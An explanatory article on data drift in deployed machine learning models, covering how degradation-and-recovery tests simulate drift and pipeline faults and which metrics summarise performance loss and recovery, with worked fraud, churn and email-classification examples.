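# Data drift and degradation-and-recovery testing of deployed machine learning models

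## What is data drift, and how does a degradation-and-recovery test work?

Data drift is any change over time in the data that a deployed machine learning model receives. A model learns from past examples, so its predictions tend to get worse when new cases stop resembling them. A degradation-and-recovery test deliberately introduces such a change, then measures how far the model's performance falls and how well it recovers.

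A bank might flag fraudulent card payments with a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes. Developers trained the model on examples from last year's payments, which are its training data. Each payment had a label, the correct answer ("fraud" or "legitimate"), which the bank worked out afterwards, largely from customers' complaints. The classifier now scores this year's payments, but shoppers and thieves both behave somewhat differently than they did last year.

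Four measures describe how well the classifier performs. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the classifier flags. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

The choice of metric matters because accuracy can hide a large decline in performance when fraud is rare. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and the classifier flags 1,200 payments, 800 of them correctly. Precision is 67%, recall is 80% and F1 is 73%. Accuracy is 99.4%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99%. If fraudsters then change their methods so that the classifier catches only 400 of the 1,000 frauds, and it still raises 400 false alarms, F1 drops to 44% while accuracy drops only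 to 99.0%.

### What changes when data drift

X stands for the inputs (the amount, the shop, the hour) and Y for the label. P(X) is the distribution of the inputs, meaning how often each kind of payment turns up. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, is the chance that a payment with particular features is fraud. Their product is P(X, Y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) defines drift as a difference in that joint distribution between times t and t + w: Pₜ(X, Y) ≠ Pₜ₊w(X, Y). The paper also reports a proposal that the new pattern must last for at least two time points, so that a momentary outlier doesn't count as drift.

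Data drift, in the strict sense, is a change in P(X). For example, when customers start using phone wallets, the mix of payments changes, but a payment with given features is still as likely to be fraud as before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, if thieves who used to buy electronics at night switch to small grocery purchases at midday, a payment that would almost certainly have been legitimate last year now carries a real risk of fraud.

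A pipeline fault changes the recorded data without any change in the behaviour being recorded. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued jointly with other agencies, gives the example of a data field that switches from miles to kilometres. If the bank's classifier uses the distance between the shop and the cardholder's home, a purchase 300 miles away is now recorded as 483, which the classifier treats as miles. Both P(X) and P(Y|X) have changed in the recorded data, so the statistics alone may not distinguish the fault from a real change in behaviour. Unlike a real change, the fault has to be fixed by correcting the conversion, because retraining would only fit the model to the faulty data.

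The balance of classes, P(Y), can also change, and researchers disagree about whether this matters. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, say that it would not normally affect accuracy, while Bayram and colleagues think a large change could affect performance. The bank example suggests that the effect depends on the measure. If frauds double to 2,000 in every 100,000 payments, and the classifier still catches 80% of them and wrongly flags the same share of legitimate payments, recall stays the same, accuracy falls slightly to 99.2% and precision rises from 67% to 80%.

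Researchers use the terms for drift inconsistently. Bayram and colleagues list "covariate shift" and "virtual drift" among the names for a change in P(X), and "real concept drift" and "conditional shift" among those for a change in P(Y|X). They find "concept shift" used both for a change in P(Y|X) and for any sudden drift. Some authors call all of these changes "data drift". The Australian Cyber Security Centre, for example, applies the term to a switch to kilometres, the arrival of a new type of malware and a changed relation between inputs and outputs. Ackerman and colleagues use "data drift" only for changes that affect a model's performance. The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) defines the two types of change in the usual way, but seems to reverse them in a card-fraud example, which treats holiday spending as a change in P(Y|X) and thieves' new tactics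 as a change in P(X).

The strict usage is worth keeping because the two kinds of change call for different repairs. According to *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026), a change in P(Y|X) typically requires retraining or resetting the model, whereas a change in P(X) is only correlated with the need to do so.

Drift also varies in speed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes each drift by its start and end points and calls the distance between them its width. Sudden drift has a width of zero or close to it. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of consumer behaviour changing when COVID-19 arrived. Gradual drift takes time, and the old and new patterns coexist while the new one takes over. Some authors also distinguish "incremental" drift, which *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes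 as a smooth change in the process that generates the data, with no period in which two versions coexist. For most purposes, "gradual" covers both.

Recurring drift is a pattern that goes away and comes back, such as the difference between weekday and weekend use of public transport, or the rise in shopping before the holidays. It makes recovery hard to measure. If the bank's F1 falls in December and returns in January after engineers retrain the model at Christmas, the retraining may not have caused any of the recovery.

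### Why a large change can be harmless and a small one costly

*Failing Loudly* (2018), an early comparison of methods for detecting shifts in data, noted that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a simple example of a benign shift. Points lie in a square, and their class depends, apart from a little noise, on whether they fall inside a quarter-circle around one corner. The points are spread evenly at first, but later concentrate near that corner. This changes the input distribution, P(X), but a model that has learned the boundary of the quarter-circle will still classify nearly every point correctly.

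A model's error rate is the sum of P(x) × m(x) over all inputs, where m(x) is the chance that the model errs on input x. If P(Y|X) does not change, neither does m(x), and the error rate changes by the sum of [P_new(x) − P_old(x)] × m(x). Suppose the bank's classifier errs on 4% of phone-wallet payments and 0.4% of all others. If phone wallets grow from 5% to 20% of payments, the error rate nearly doubles, from 0.58% to 1.12%. If supermarket payments double at the expense of petrol stations, and the classifier errs equally often on both, the error rate stays the same, however large the shift in inputs.

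Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *When to Trust a PFN* about a model's "mistake region", the set of inputs it gets wrong. The change in accuracy depends only on how much data move into or out of that region. They measured 14 shifts on models that take a labelled table as context and classify new rows without further training. Seven of the shifts lowered accuracy by less than five points or not at all, and in two of those seven accuracy rose, once by 9.4 points. The other seven lowered it by between 7.4 and 83.5 points. Researchers picked these benchmark datasets, so the even split is a poor guide to how often drift does harm in deployment, but the results do show that a detected change is weak evidence of damage.

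The size of a shift is also a poor guide to how much it will hurt a model. Nguyen and colleagues compared two shifts of equal magnitude in a two-dimensional example. Rotating the boundary between the classes hurt the model, while sliding the inputs along the boundary did not. *Control+Shift* (Friedman and Chowers, 2024) used generative models to produce sets of images with shifts of increasing strength. The accuracy of commonly used networks fell steadily as the shifts grew, even where a person would barely notice a difference.

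So inspecting the inputs will not settle how much a given drift hurts. Somebody has to measure the performance.

### The steps of the test

The testers begin with a baseline, a record of the classifier's ordinary performance over a period long enough to show how much it normally varies. If a model's F1 normally varies by three points, a two-point fall means little. The testers also decide in advance what will count as harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose issuing a warning only when R_T > R_S + ε, where R_S is the model's expected error on data like its training data, R_T is its expected error on the new data, and ε is a tolerance that the user chooses. A bank might tolerate two points of extra error and ignore any drift that raises error by less.

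The testers then introduce a known drift, which they can do by replaying later records, altering inputs or mixing in unfamiliar cases. Because they know when the change began, how large it is and what the right answers are, they can measure how long after the true start each later event occurs. Nobody has that information in live operation, where the bank may wait weeks for complaints before it learns which payments were fraudulent.

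From this point on, the testers track performance but don't otherwise intervene. The normal alarms, staff and repair procedures have to detect and correct the degradation. An engineer who knows the schedule and retrains the model a day early spoils the measurement.

The performance curve plots performance against time, and the dip is the stretch from the start of the fall to the next steady level. Suppose the bank's F1 is 73 when the testers introduce the thieves' new methods. It drops to 44 by day 3. An alarm goes off on day 9, a retrained model goes live on day 16, and F1 settles at 70 on day 18. The detection delay is nine days, and the maximum performance loss is 29 points, assuming that F1 would otherwise have stayed at 73. If the bank's target was 95% of the baseline, the restoration time is 18 days. The recovery level is 96% of the baseline, and the testers must keep watching to learn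 whether F1 regains the last three points. Running a second copy of the system on undisturbed data helps them check whether F1 would have stayed at 73 and avoid crediting a repair with a recovery that seasonal changes would have brought anyway.

Parts of this procedure are some years old. Ackerman and colleagues, at IBM, recorded a baseline of how confident a classifier was in its answers, then mixed in rising shares of images from a class they had left out of its training data. They looked for the smallest share that set off the alarm in at least half of 50 or more runs. In one example with photographs of objects, unfamiliar images made little visible difference at 4% of the mix, and the alarm began to respond at 7%. This tested the alarm, but not how long a repair would take or whether it would work.

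The choice of what to test determines what testers can measure. They can measure only degradation in a fixed model, which nobody updates, because its performance recovers only if the old data return. To measure recovery as well, they can test the whole system, including the model, the monitoring and the people or software that make repairs. The result then reflects the performance of the whole system, so a mediocre model with quick retraining may score better than an excellent one whose alarms nobody reads.

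*RESMETRIC* (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025), which presents a software tool for analysing performance curves, compares four classifiers that identify gases in a pipe from the readings of sensors that degrade with age. This is a slow data pipeline fault, since the gases themselves do not change. The classifier that was trained only once got worse over time and stayed below 80% accuracy for the whole period. The other three kept learning from newer data and stayed above 80% until near the end. Testing only the fixed classifier would have measured its performance fairly, but the result would have badly misled an operator about what to expect with regular updates.

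### Robustness, resilience and security

Robustness usually means a model's ability to keep performing well during a disturbance, while resilience means its ability to recover afterward. A classifier whose F1 slips from 73 to 70 and stays there is fairly robust but shows no resilience. If its F1 instead fell to 44 for two weeks and then returned to 73, it would be resilient but not robust. The small permanent drop produces a larger total F1 shortfall than the two-week drop after about 19 weeks.

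In the United States, a common reference for these terms is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which NIST is revising. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those removals would not affect the definitions used here.

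In the framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST uses an international standard's definition of robustness, which is a system's ability to maintain "its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". It describes resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". The two concepts overlap considerably, because NIST also calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected events or, where necessary, "degrade safely and gracefully". Koenig and colleagues likewise treat robustness, which they measure as the lowest performance during a disruption, as one of several metrics of resilience. A degradation-and-recovery test can report on both without settling where to draw the line between them, because the depth of the drop and the recovery can be measured separately on the same performance curve.

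NIST says security "includes resilience" and adds "protocols to avoid, protect against, respond to, or recover from attacks". If testers design the drift to imitate what a thief would do on purpose, the test is relevant to response and recovery, but much less so to avoidance and protection. NIST lists the theft of models and training data among common security concerns, and a bank's classifier could recover within a day from every change in thieves' tactics while an outsider secretly copied it.

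## How can drift be simulated?

Real drift is hard to obtain for testing. Ackerman and colleagues point out that developers who have records of a past change usually train the model on them, so it has already learned from that change. Testers therefore generate artificial data, resample or corrupt real records, or replay old records to a model trained only on even older ones.

### Generating artificial streams

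A tester can simulate drift by writing a rule that generates a stream of inputs and labels, one case after another, and changing the rule at a chosen moment. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (2026), a benchmark for programs that spot anomalies, uses the simple rule Tᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ + sᵢ, where μᵢ is the normal level, εᵢ is a little random noise, and sᵢ is an occasional spike that the program should flag. For sudden drift, μᵢ jumps from 0 to 2.5 halfway through the stream. For continuous drift it rises linearly from 0 to 3, and for recurring drift it alternates between 0 and 2. In the sudden-drift stream, a reading of 2.5 is an anomaly before the jump but normal after it, so P(Y|X) has changed.

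Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, describes seven generators for testing classifiers. In one, SEA, each case consists of three numbers. The third is irrelevant, and the class depends on whether the sum of the first two exceeds a threshold. Suppose those two numbers range evenly and independently from 0 to 10, and the tester raises the threshold from 8 to 9. The 8.5% of cases with a sum between 8 and 9 change class, so a model that had been perfect drops to 91.5% accuracy, and the tester knows exactly when the drop happens.

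Testers don't always control the size of the change this well. For four of the seven generators, Komorniczak produced sudden drift by restarting the generator with a new random seed, which sets when the change happens but leaves its size random. The new rule may even be easier to learn than the old one. Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, measured recovery only after the first change in their sudden-drift stream because the later changes made the task easier.

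To simulate gradual drift, the tester mixes cases that follow the old pattern with cases that follow the new one. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, the chance that a case follows the new pattern rises linearly: p(t) = (t − start) ÷ width. With a width of 1,000 cases, a case arriving 250 cases after the start has a 25% chance of following the new pattern. Researchers also mix two streams to measure recovery.

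Simulated data can be unrealistic. *CaDrift* (2026) criticises most generators for using simple functions and for drawing each case independently of the one before. In a bank's real payments, for example, one busy minute tends to follow another. The CaDrift generator carries part of the random noise over from one case to the next. It also computes each variable from its causes, so the tester can change one variable's equation and leave the rest alone.

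In experiments with this generator, *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* reports that changing the inputs at the start of the causal chain clearly affected accuracy in only one of three test systems. Changing how one variable affects another made accuracy fall and then recover. Such experiments can show which kinds of change a model can handle, but someone has to invent the equations. *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) describes a compromise in which researchers slice a real dataset by one numeric feature, train a generative network on each slice, and switch from one network to another.

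### Resampling real records

A tester can also keep real records and change how often each kind appears. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, gives a formula for this. The researchers put the features on a common scale, pick a random centre μ, and give each record x the weight exp(−τ‖x − μ‖), where ‖x − μ‖ is its distance from the centre and τ sets the strength of the shift. With τ = 1, a record two units from the centre has a weight of 0.14, so it appears about a seventh as often as one at the centre. The weights don't depend on the labels, so P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same.

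A cruder version drops records. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* picks a random moment in a real dataset and, from then on, discards every record in which one feature exceeds its earlier median. This also leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. Another procedure in the paper discards some of the records in one class, which changes P(Y|X). If a bank's testers drop half of all frauds, a type of payment that used to be fraudulent half the time is now fraudulent a third of the time. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle note in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) that a change in the balance of classes can change P(Y|X).

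Resampling by recorded features can't reproduce a change caused by an unrecorded variable. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of changes in P(Y|X) in tabular data to such missing variables. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* gives a medical example. Severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If severity is missing from the data and patients become sicker, treated patients will recover less often, even though the treatment works as well as before. Testers can instead force a change in P(Y|X) by relabelling every case of one class as another, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* does, but real changes rarely affect every case in a class.

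The same framework first shuffles the records to remove any drift already in them. Shuffling also destroys seasonal patterns and every other pattern in time, which can matter a great deal. On a widely used electricity dataset, Verma and colleagues found that repeating the previous label gave high accuracy, and that some learning algorithms did worse.

### Injecting faults

To simulate a pipeline fault, testers take labelled records and damage them in the way the fault would. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, use six faults:

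- One field goes missing.
- A join fails. A join combines tables by matching identifiers, so its failure removes every field that one of the tables supplied.
- A daily summary stops refreshing, and the model keeps receiving an old one.
- A live feed falls behind, so the latest events are absent.
- A conversion changes for one field, such as its scale or the way it groups categories.
- A software update changes several such conversions at once, for some of the records.

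The testers then fill any gaps the way the live pipeline would and pass the records to the model. Since the world has not changed, the old labels are still correct. Testers can also run the same cases with and without the fault, and the difference in results is the effect of the fault. *PuckTrick* (2025) presents a library that automates the damage by adding common errors to a clean dataset.

The usual shortcut is to damage records at random, but real faults are seldom random. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns. In 91% of those columns, they could use a record's other fields to predict whether the value was missing, with an F1 above 90%. They also built a program that searches for the most damaging plausible pattern of errors. Patterns that affected around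 5% of the data hurt performance far more than random or hand-made errors did. Searching for the worst case will overstate the damage that real faults usually do, while blanking out random cells probably understates it.

### Replaying dated records

Testers run a replay by sorting records by date, training the model on the earliest ones and presenting the rest in order of arrival. The model must predict each case before learning from it. Verma and colleagues also hold back each label until a set number of further cases have arrived, which imitates the wait for a customer's complaint. They use only datasets whose rows are in order of arrival. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) cites an argument that all tabular data are inherently temporal, which would make date order the natural default wherever records have timestamps.

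The drift in a replay is real, including the seasonal changes and hidden causes that resampling misses, but the tester has almost no control over it. Verma and colleagues list the type of drift in all five of their real streams as "unknown", and testers can't measure detection delay without knowing when the drift began. The INSECTS streams, which Iovine and colleagues use, are an exception because they combine real data with marked drift points.

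Leest and colleagues warn that differences between two periods in old records may come from changes in data collection as well as changes in the population. Their loan data contain only loans with a known outcome, so a recent loan appears only if it was resolved early. They therefore sampled test batches only from the first two years of the evaluation period. A replay is also limited to events that were recorded, so a bank can't use one to test a model against a type of fraud it has never encountered.

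### The 2021 framework for grading an alarm

Ackerman and colleagues worried that after any alteration to a record, the tester may no longer know its correct label, and the record may even be impossible. Multiplying a borrower's income by ten, for example, might change the correct lending decision. Their framework includes such changes, along with label-preserving ones such as rotating a picture of a dog, but they mostly relied on four other sources of drift: records from a class left out of training, records left out by some other criterion, images from a different dataset, and random data.

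Leaving a class out of training and mixing it back in later, as described earlier, does not change what the data means. When the researchers did this with handwritten digits, a "3" was still a "3", but the model was certain to misclassify it because it had no such class. They repeated the test for every digit, using a new model each time, and kept the familiar digits in their original proportions so that the unfamiliar digit was the only change.

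The test graded the confidence-based alarm by the smallest share of unfamiliar examples that reliably set it off. With a neural network that was 99% accurate on the digits, only 1% or 2% of unfamiliar digits was enough. With a simpler classifier that was 92% accurate, it took 4% on average. For photographs of objects, it took 6% to 14%, except when cars were the unfamiliar class, in which case the alarm never went off.

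Because the model gets every unfamiliar image wrong, these shares translate roughly into lost accuracy. The photograph classifier was 75% accurate, and its alarm went off at an average share of 8.4% unfamiliar images, when accuracy would have dropped by about six percentage points. A bank could decide whether that was soon enough. The grade is less informative when the drift may be harmless. The alarm responded to less than 1% of records when the researchers left the largest loans out of training, and they acknowledge that such drift need not affect performance.

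### Telling changed behaviour from a broken pipeline

Leest and colleagues simulate drift for a different purpose. They want to work out how well a deployed model is performing before the labels arrive. They have a reference batch of older, labelled records and a current batch without labels. If they can reproduce the current drift in the reference batch, they can use its labels to measure the effect on the model. However, as with the switch from miles to kilometres, a pipeline fault can look just like a real change in the recorded data.

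Leest and colleagues write X for the true features and X* for the recorded ones, which are the only ones the model receives. Population change, meaning a change in the customers or their behaviour, affects P(X) or P(Y|X). A pipeline fault affects P(X*|X), the distribution of recorded values given the true ones.

The running example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will fail to renew (churn). To use made-up numbers, suppose 200 of 1,000 subscribers listened to nothing last month, and half of them will leave. The other 800 listened, and 5% of them will leave. A simple model predicts that everyone with zero activity will leave. It flags 200 people, gets 100 right and misses 40 leavers, for an F1 of 59%.

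Some months later, 600 people have zero activity in the data, and the model flags all of them. If 400 of them are listeners who have lost interest, half of the 600 will leave. The model gets 300 right and misses 20 other people who leave, so its F1 rises to 65%. Alternatively, a join may have failed for half of all subscribers, and the pipeline filled in zero for 400 people who are still listening. Only 5% of those 400 will leave, so the model gets only 120 of the 600 right and its F1 falls to 32%.

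Two ways of estimating performance without new labels each assume one of these explanations, so each gives the same estimate whatever the actual cause. Importance weighting adjusts the weight of old records until their mix matches the current one. It would give each old zero-activity subscriber a weight of 3 and each active one a weight of 0.5, and estimate 65%. Optimal transport pairs current records with old ones so that the features move as little as possible overall, and keeps the old labels. It would pair 400 of the current zero-activity subscribers with people who used to listen, most of whom stayed, and estimate 32%.

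Leest and colleagues found the same pattern with a trained classifier and real subscription data. They simulated a change in behaviour by including more low-activity users, and a failed join by setting activity to zero in a random half of the records. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 30 draws.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
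|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes happened, assuming that performance had stayed the same was better than using either method, perhaps because the two effects partly cancelled out.

Their solution relies on information that many pipelines already keep, such as whether each join succeeded, how old a summary is and which software version produced a value. They compare this information between the two batches to find how often the fault occurs in the current one, then damage the reference records at the same rate. Next they apply importance weighting, using only features that the fault has not touched, or records for which the join worked. Each reference record gets the weight P_current(A) ÷ P_reference(A), where A is those comparable features. Finally, they run the model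 on the damaged, reweighted records and score it against the old labels. In the made-up example, the log would record that half the joins had failed, and zeroing half of the old records would give the correct 32%. If the log recorded no failures, the weights would give 65%.

The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would improve performance. The researchers run the test again with one fault removed and calculate the difference in F1, which would be 27 points for the failed join.

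The tests used twelve public benchmark datasets and records of music subscriptions, trip durations and loans, with faults added to data whose populations already differed. Reproducing both the population differences and the faults generally gave the most accurate estimates. For the subscription data with missing values, the estimated F1 was off by 6.8 points on average, against 9.9 for importance weighting, 15.7 for optimal transport and 11.2 for assuming no change. One exception was the loan data with missing values, where the estimated F1 was off by 3.4 points, against 2.9 for assuming no change.

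Accounting for population change reduced the average error in estimates of a repair's value for every combination of dataset, fault type and metric. In week 6 of a twelve-week case with five faults, the join was failing for many subscribers, but fixing it would have gained little, and repairing the payment categories would have gained the most. In week 12, refreshing an out-of-date activity summary would have lowered F1.

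These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers injected the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, assumed that engineers had identified every one. When they hid some of four simultaneous faults, the estimates got worse but generally remained useful. They did not test what happens when engineers blame the wrong fault. The weighting also assumes that people with the same comparable features still behave as they used to, so it would miss much concept drift. In the main experiments, the researchers removed values at random, which Zhu and colleagues' census results suggest is unusual in practice.

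### Does simulated drift predict real drift?

Few studies directly compare simulated drift with real drift. The clearest is *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that label every pixel of a street photograph. The models were run on artificially degraded images and on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. Across models, the correlation between average performance on the two sets was 0.759, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The paper concludes that artificial corruption is generally a reliable proxy for real corruption.

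That seems too generous for anyone who cares about a particular kind of drift. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog (0.680) much better than artificial fog did, so a simulation's resemblance to real conditions is not a reliable guide to its usefulness. A correlation across models also helps to pick the better model but doesn't show how much its performance will drop. Even that choice may depend on the severity of the simulated change, since *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that rankings of image classifiers can shift with severity.

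Simulated drift can also make a remedy look more effective than it is on real-world data. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares image networks trained from scratch with versions pretrained on other images. Pretraining improved one small network's results by 19 points on datasets with controlled shifts and 8 points on real-world datasets. For a larger network, the gains were 23 and 15 points. The two groups of datasets contain different tasks, so the type of shift may not explain the whole gap, but a team that had tested only on controlled shifts would have overestimated the gains on the real-world datasets.

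The evidence is thinner for tabular data. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* found that mostly the same drift detectors did best on generated streams and on seven real datasets. However, the researchers had also injected the drift into the real datasets. The result therefore suggests that artificial data may be good enough for ranking detectors, but it does not show whether artificial drift is also good enough.

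For now, simulated drift looks most trustworthy for measurements that mainly require knowing when the drift began, such as how long engineers take to put a retrained model into service after an alarm. To estimate how far performance will fall, a bank would do better to replay its own records and treat simulated falls as rough guesses, because a simulation can miss real ones. In Leest and colleagues' churn case, for example, the model's performance dropped sharply in week 8 as the churn rate nearly doubled. The drop was in the real data before the researchers added any faults. They could not establish its cause, and their simulation did not reproduce it.

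## Which metrics describe the fall and the recovery?

Performance curves are hard to compare by eye, so researchers reduce each one to a few numbers. Many of these metrics grew out of earthquake engineering, where researchers introduced the "resilience curve" in 2003 to study how communities lose and regain services after a shock. Others come from research on models that keep learning from a stream of data. Researchers in the two fields often use different names for nearly the same quantity.

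One invented example illustrates nearly all of the metrics. Suppose the bank also uses a classifier to sort customers' emails by subject. The subjects are about equally common, so accuracy is a fair measure. Weekly accuracy is 0.90 in weeks 0 to 3. Then the bank launches a new product and customers start writing about it. Accuracy in weeks 4 to 9 is 0.80, 0.70, 0.75, 0.82, 0.88 and 0.88.

### Eight metrics from one curve

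RESMETRIC, a software tool by Koenig and colleagues, works on any performance curve scaled from 0 to 1. In the formulas below, Q(t) is performance at time t, and the testers observe the system from t₀ to t₁. The dip runs from t_d to t_ns. In the example, t_d is week 3, the last normal reading, and t_ns is week 8, when accuracy settles. Q_before, Q_min and Q_after are the performance at the start of the dip, at its lowest point and at its end.

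| Metric | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | ∫Q(t)dt ÷ (t₁ − t₀) | 0.838 |
| Time below a threshold θ | total time with Q(t) < θ | 4 weekly readings, for θ = 0.85 |
| Minimum performance | lowest Q(t) | 0.70 |
| Recovery rate | 1 ÷ (t_ns − t_d) | 0.20 per week |
| Adaptive capacity | Q_after ÷ Q_before | 0.978 |
| Recovery ability | (Q_after − Q_min) ÷ (Q_before − Q_min) | 0.90 |
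| Time-averaged performance loss (TAPL) | ∫[Q_before − Q(t)]dt ÷ (t_ns − t_d) | 0.108 |
| Integrated resilience metric (IRM) | Q_min × rapidity × recovery ability ÷ (1 + TAPL) | 0.34 |

The area under the curve is the average height of the curve over the whole window. The tool calculates it by joining the readings with straight lines and adding up the area beneath them. Without the disruption, it would have been 0.90. Users can also give recent readings more weight, which turns the metric into a moving average.

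Time below a threshold suits an operator who has promised a certain level of service, but it depends heavily on the threshold chosen. In the example, two readings fall below 0.80, four below 0.85 and six below 0.89, and the last count will keep growing if accuracy stays at 0.88. The tool also counts separate drops below the threshold, which distinguishes one four-week failure from four one-week failures.

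The area and the time below a threshold can be calculated without deciding where a dip begins and ends. The other metrics describe one dip at a time, so someone has to mark its boundaries first.

Koenig and colleagues recommend minimum performance when even a brief drop in performance can do great harm, such as when a self-driving car's sensors lose accuracy while it is avoiding an obstacle. The maximum performance loss, 0.20 in the bank example, carries more information about the drift. A classifier that fell from 0.75 to 0.70 would have the same minimum as the bank's classifier but would have lost only 0.05.

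The recovery rate is the reciprocal of the dip's length. The name is misleading because that length includes the fall as well as the climb, and the rate ignores depth. A five-week dip of one point therefore has the same recovery rate as a five-week dip of 20 points.

Adaptive capacity and recovery ability both describe the recovery level, but their values can differ widely. If accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.86 and stayed there, adaptive capacity would be 0.956, a high score, while recovery ability would be zero because none of the lost accuracy came back. Operators need adaptive capacity to judge how good the system is now and recovery ability to judge whether the repair worked. However, recovery ability is unreliable when the drop is small. If accuracy goes from 0.90 to 0.89 and then to 0.91, perhaps by chance, recovery ability is 200%.

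### What an area hides

A loss of 0.40 for one week covers the same area as a loss of 0.05 for eight weeks. If the bank receives 10,000 emails a week, each dip adds 4,000 misrouted emails. If every error does the operator the same harm, the two dips are equally bad and the area is the right measure. But 4,000 misrouted emails in one week could overwhelm the staff who correct them, while 500 a week might go unnoticed for all eight weeks.

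Dividing the area under the curve by time gives an average over the window, so the dip lowers the score less when the window is longer. Twenty more quiet weeks at 0.88 would raise the example's score from 0.838 to 0.867 without any change in the dip. Two systems can be compared on this metric only if their windows are the same length and the drift starts at the same point in each.

TAPL avoids that dilution by averaging over the dip alone, but it ignores how long the dip lasted. A loss of 0.10 has the same TAPL whether it lasts a week or a year. The total area between the expected and observed curves avoids both problems. In the example, it is 0.54 accuracy-weeks by week 8, or about 5,400 extra errors at 10,000 emails a week, and each further week at 0.88 accuracy adds another 200. Researchers summarise the ageing of malware detectors with a similar area.

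### Combining everything into one score

The integrated resilience metric combines several of these quantities with rapidity, which is the average slope of the recovery divided by the average slope of the fall. In the example, accuracy fell by 0.10 a week for two weeks and rose by 0.06 a week for three, so rapidity is 0.6. The score is 0.70 × 0.6 × 0.90 ÷ 1.108 = 0.34.

Koenig and colleagues adapted the score from an older formula for infrastructure, which divided by TAPL itself. That formula fails when a system ends up better than it began, because the area of "loss", and therefore the score, can then be negative. Adding 1 to TAPL keeps the divisor positive but also makes the score much less sensitive to the loss. Halving the example's TAPL would have doubled the old score but raises the new one by only 5%.

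The tool's creators warn that the product contains hidden weights, since rapidity can take any value while most of the other ingredients stay between 0 and 1. The problem is worse for sudden drift, because rapidity then depends on how often testers take readings. Suppose accuracy drops from 0.90 to 0.70 within an hour and then climbs by 0.06 a week. With weekly readings, the fall appears to be 0.20 a week, so rapidity is 0.3. With daily readings, it appears to be 0.20 a day, or 1.4 a week, so rapidity is 0.04. Switching from weekly to daily readings therefore cuts the integrated score to about a seventh, even though the drop and recovery are the same. Such a score may help rank systems that testers measured in exactly the same way, but it is poorly suited to use in a contract.

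### Measuring recovery against what is attainable

The metrics so far define full recovery as a return to the level before the dip. That is reasonable only if the new data are as easy to classify as the old. If emails about the new product are vaguer than the rest, even a perfect repair might leave accuracy at 0.88.

Shaker and Hüllermeier, in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, call this the problem of the missing baseline. Their remedy is to run the same learning algorithm on three streams in parallel. Stream A contains only the old pattern and stream B only the new one. Each is a "pure" stream, which the researchers keep stable by shuffling its records. Stream C drifts from one to the other. At time t, its next case comes from A with probability

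λ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(4(t − t₀) ÷ w))

and from B otherwise. Here t₀ is the midpoint of the drift and w sets its width. At the midpoint, half of the cases follow the old pattern. Half a width earlier the share is 88%, and half a width later it is 12%.

The performance curve for A then indicates how well the algorithm would have done without drift, and the curve for B indicates the best it could do after the drift. Shaker and Hüllermeier measure restoration time, which they call "duration", from the moment the curve for C drops below 95% of the curve for A until it reaches 95% of the curve for B. They divide the result by the length of the whole stream.

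Suppose the classifier in the email example would have reached 0.90 accuracy on either pure stream, which puts the 95% level at 0.855. Accuracy is below that level from week 4 and above it again in week 8, so restoration takes four weeks. If restoration required a full return to 0.90, the model would not be restored within the ten weeks. A report of "restored after four weeks" therefore means little without the level used. Stating the time in weeks also helps, because dividing by the length of the stream would give 0.4 for this test but 0.1 for the same recovery in a 40-week stream.

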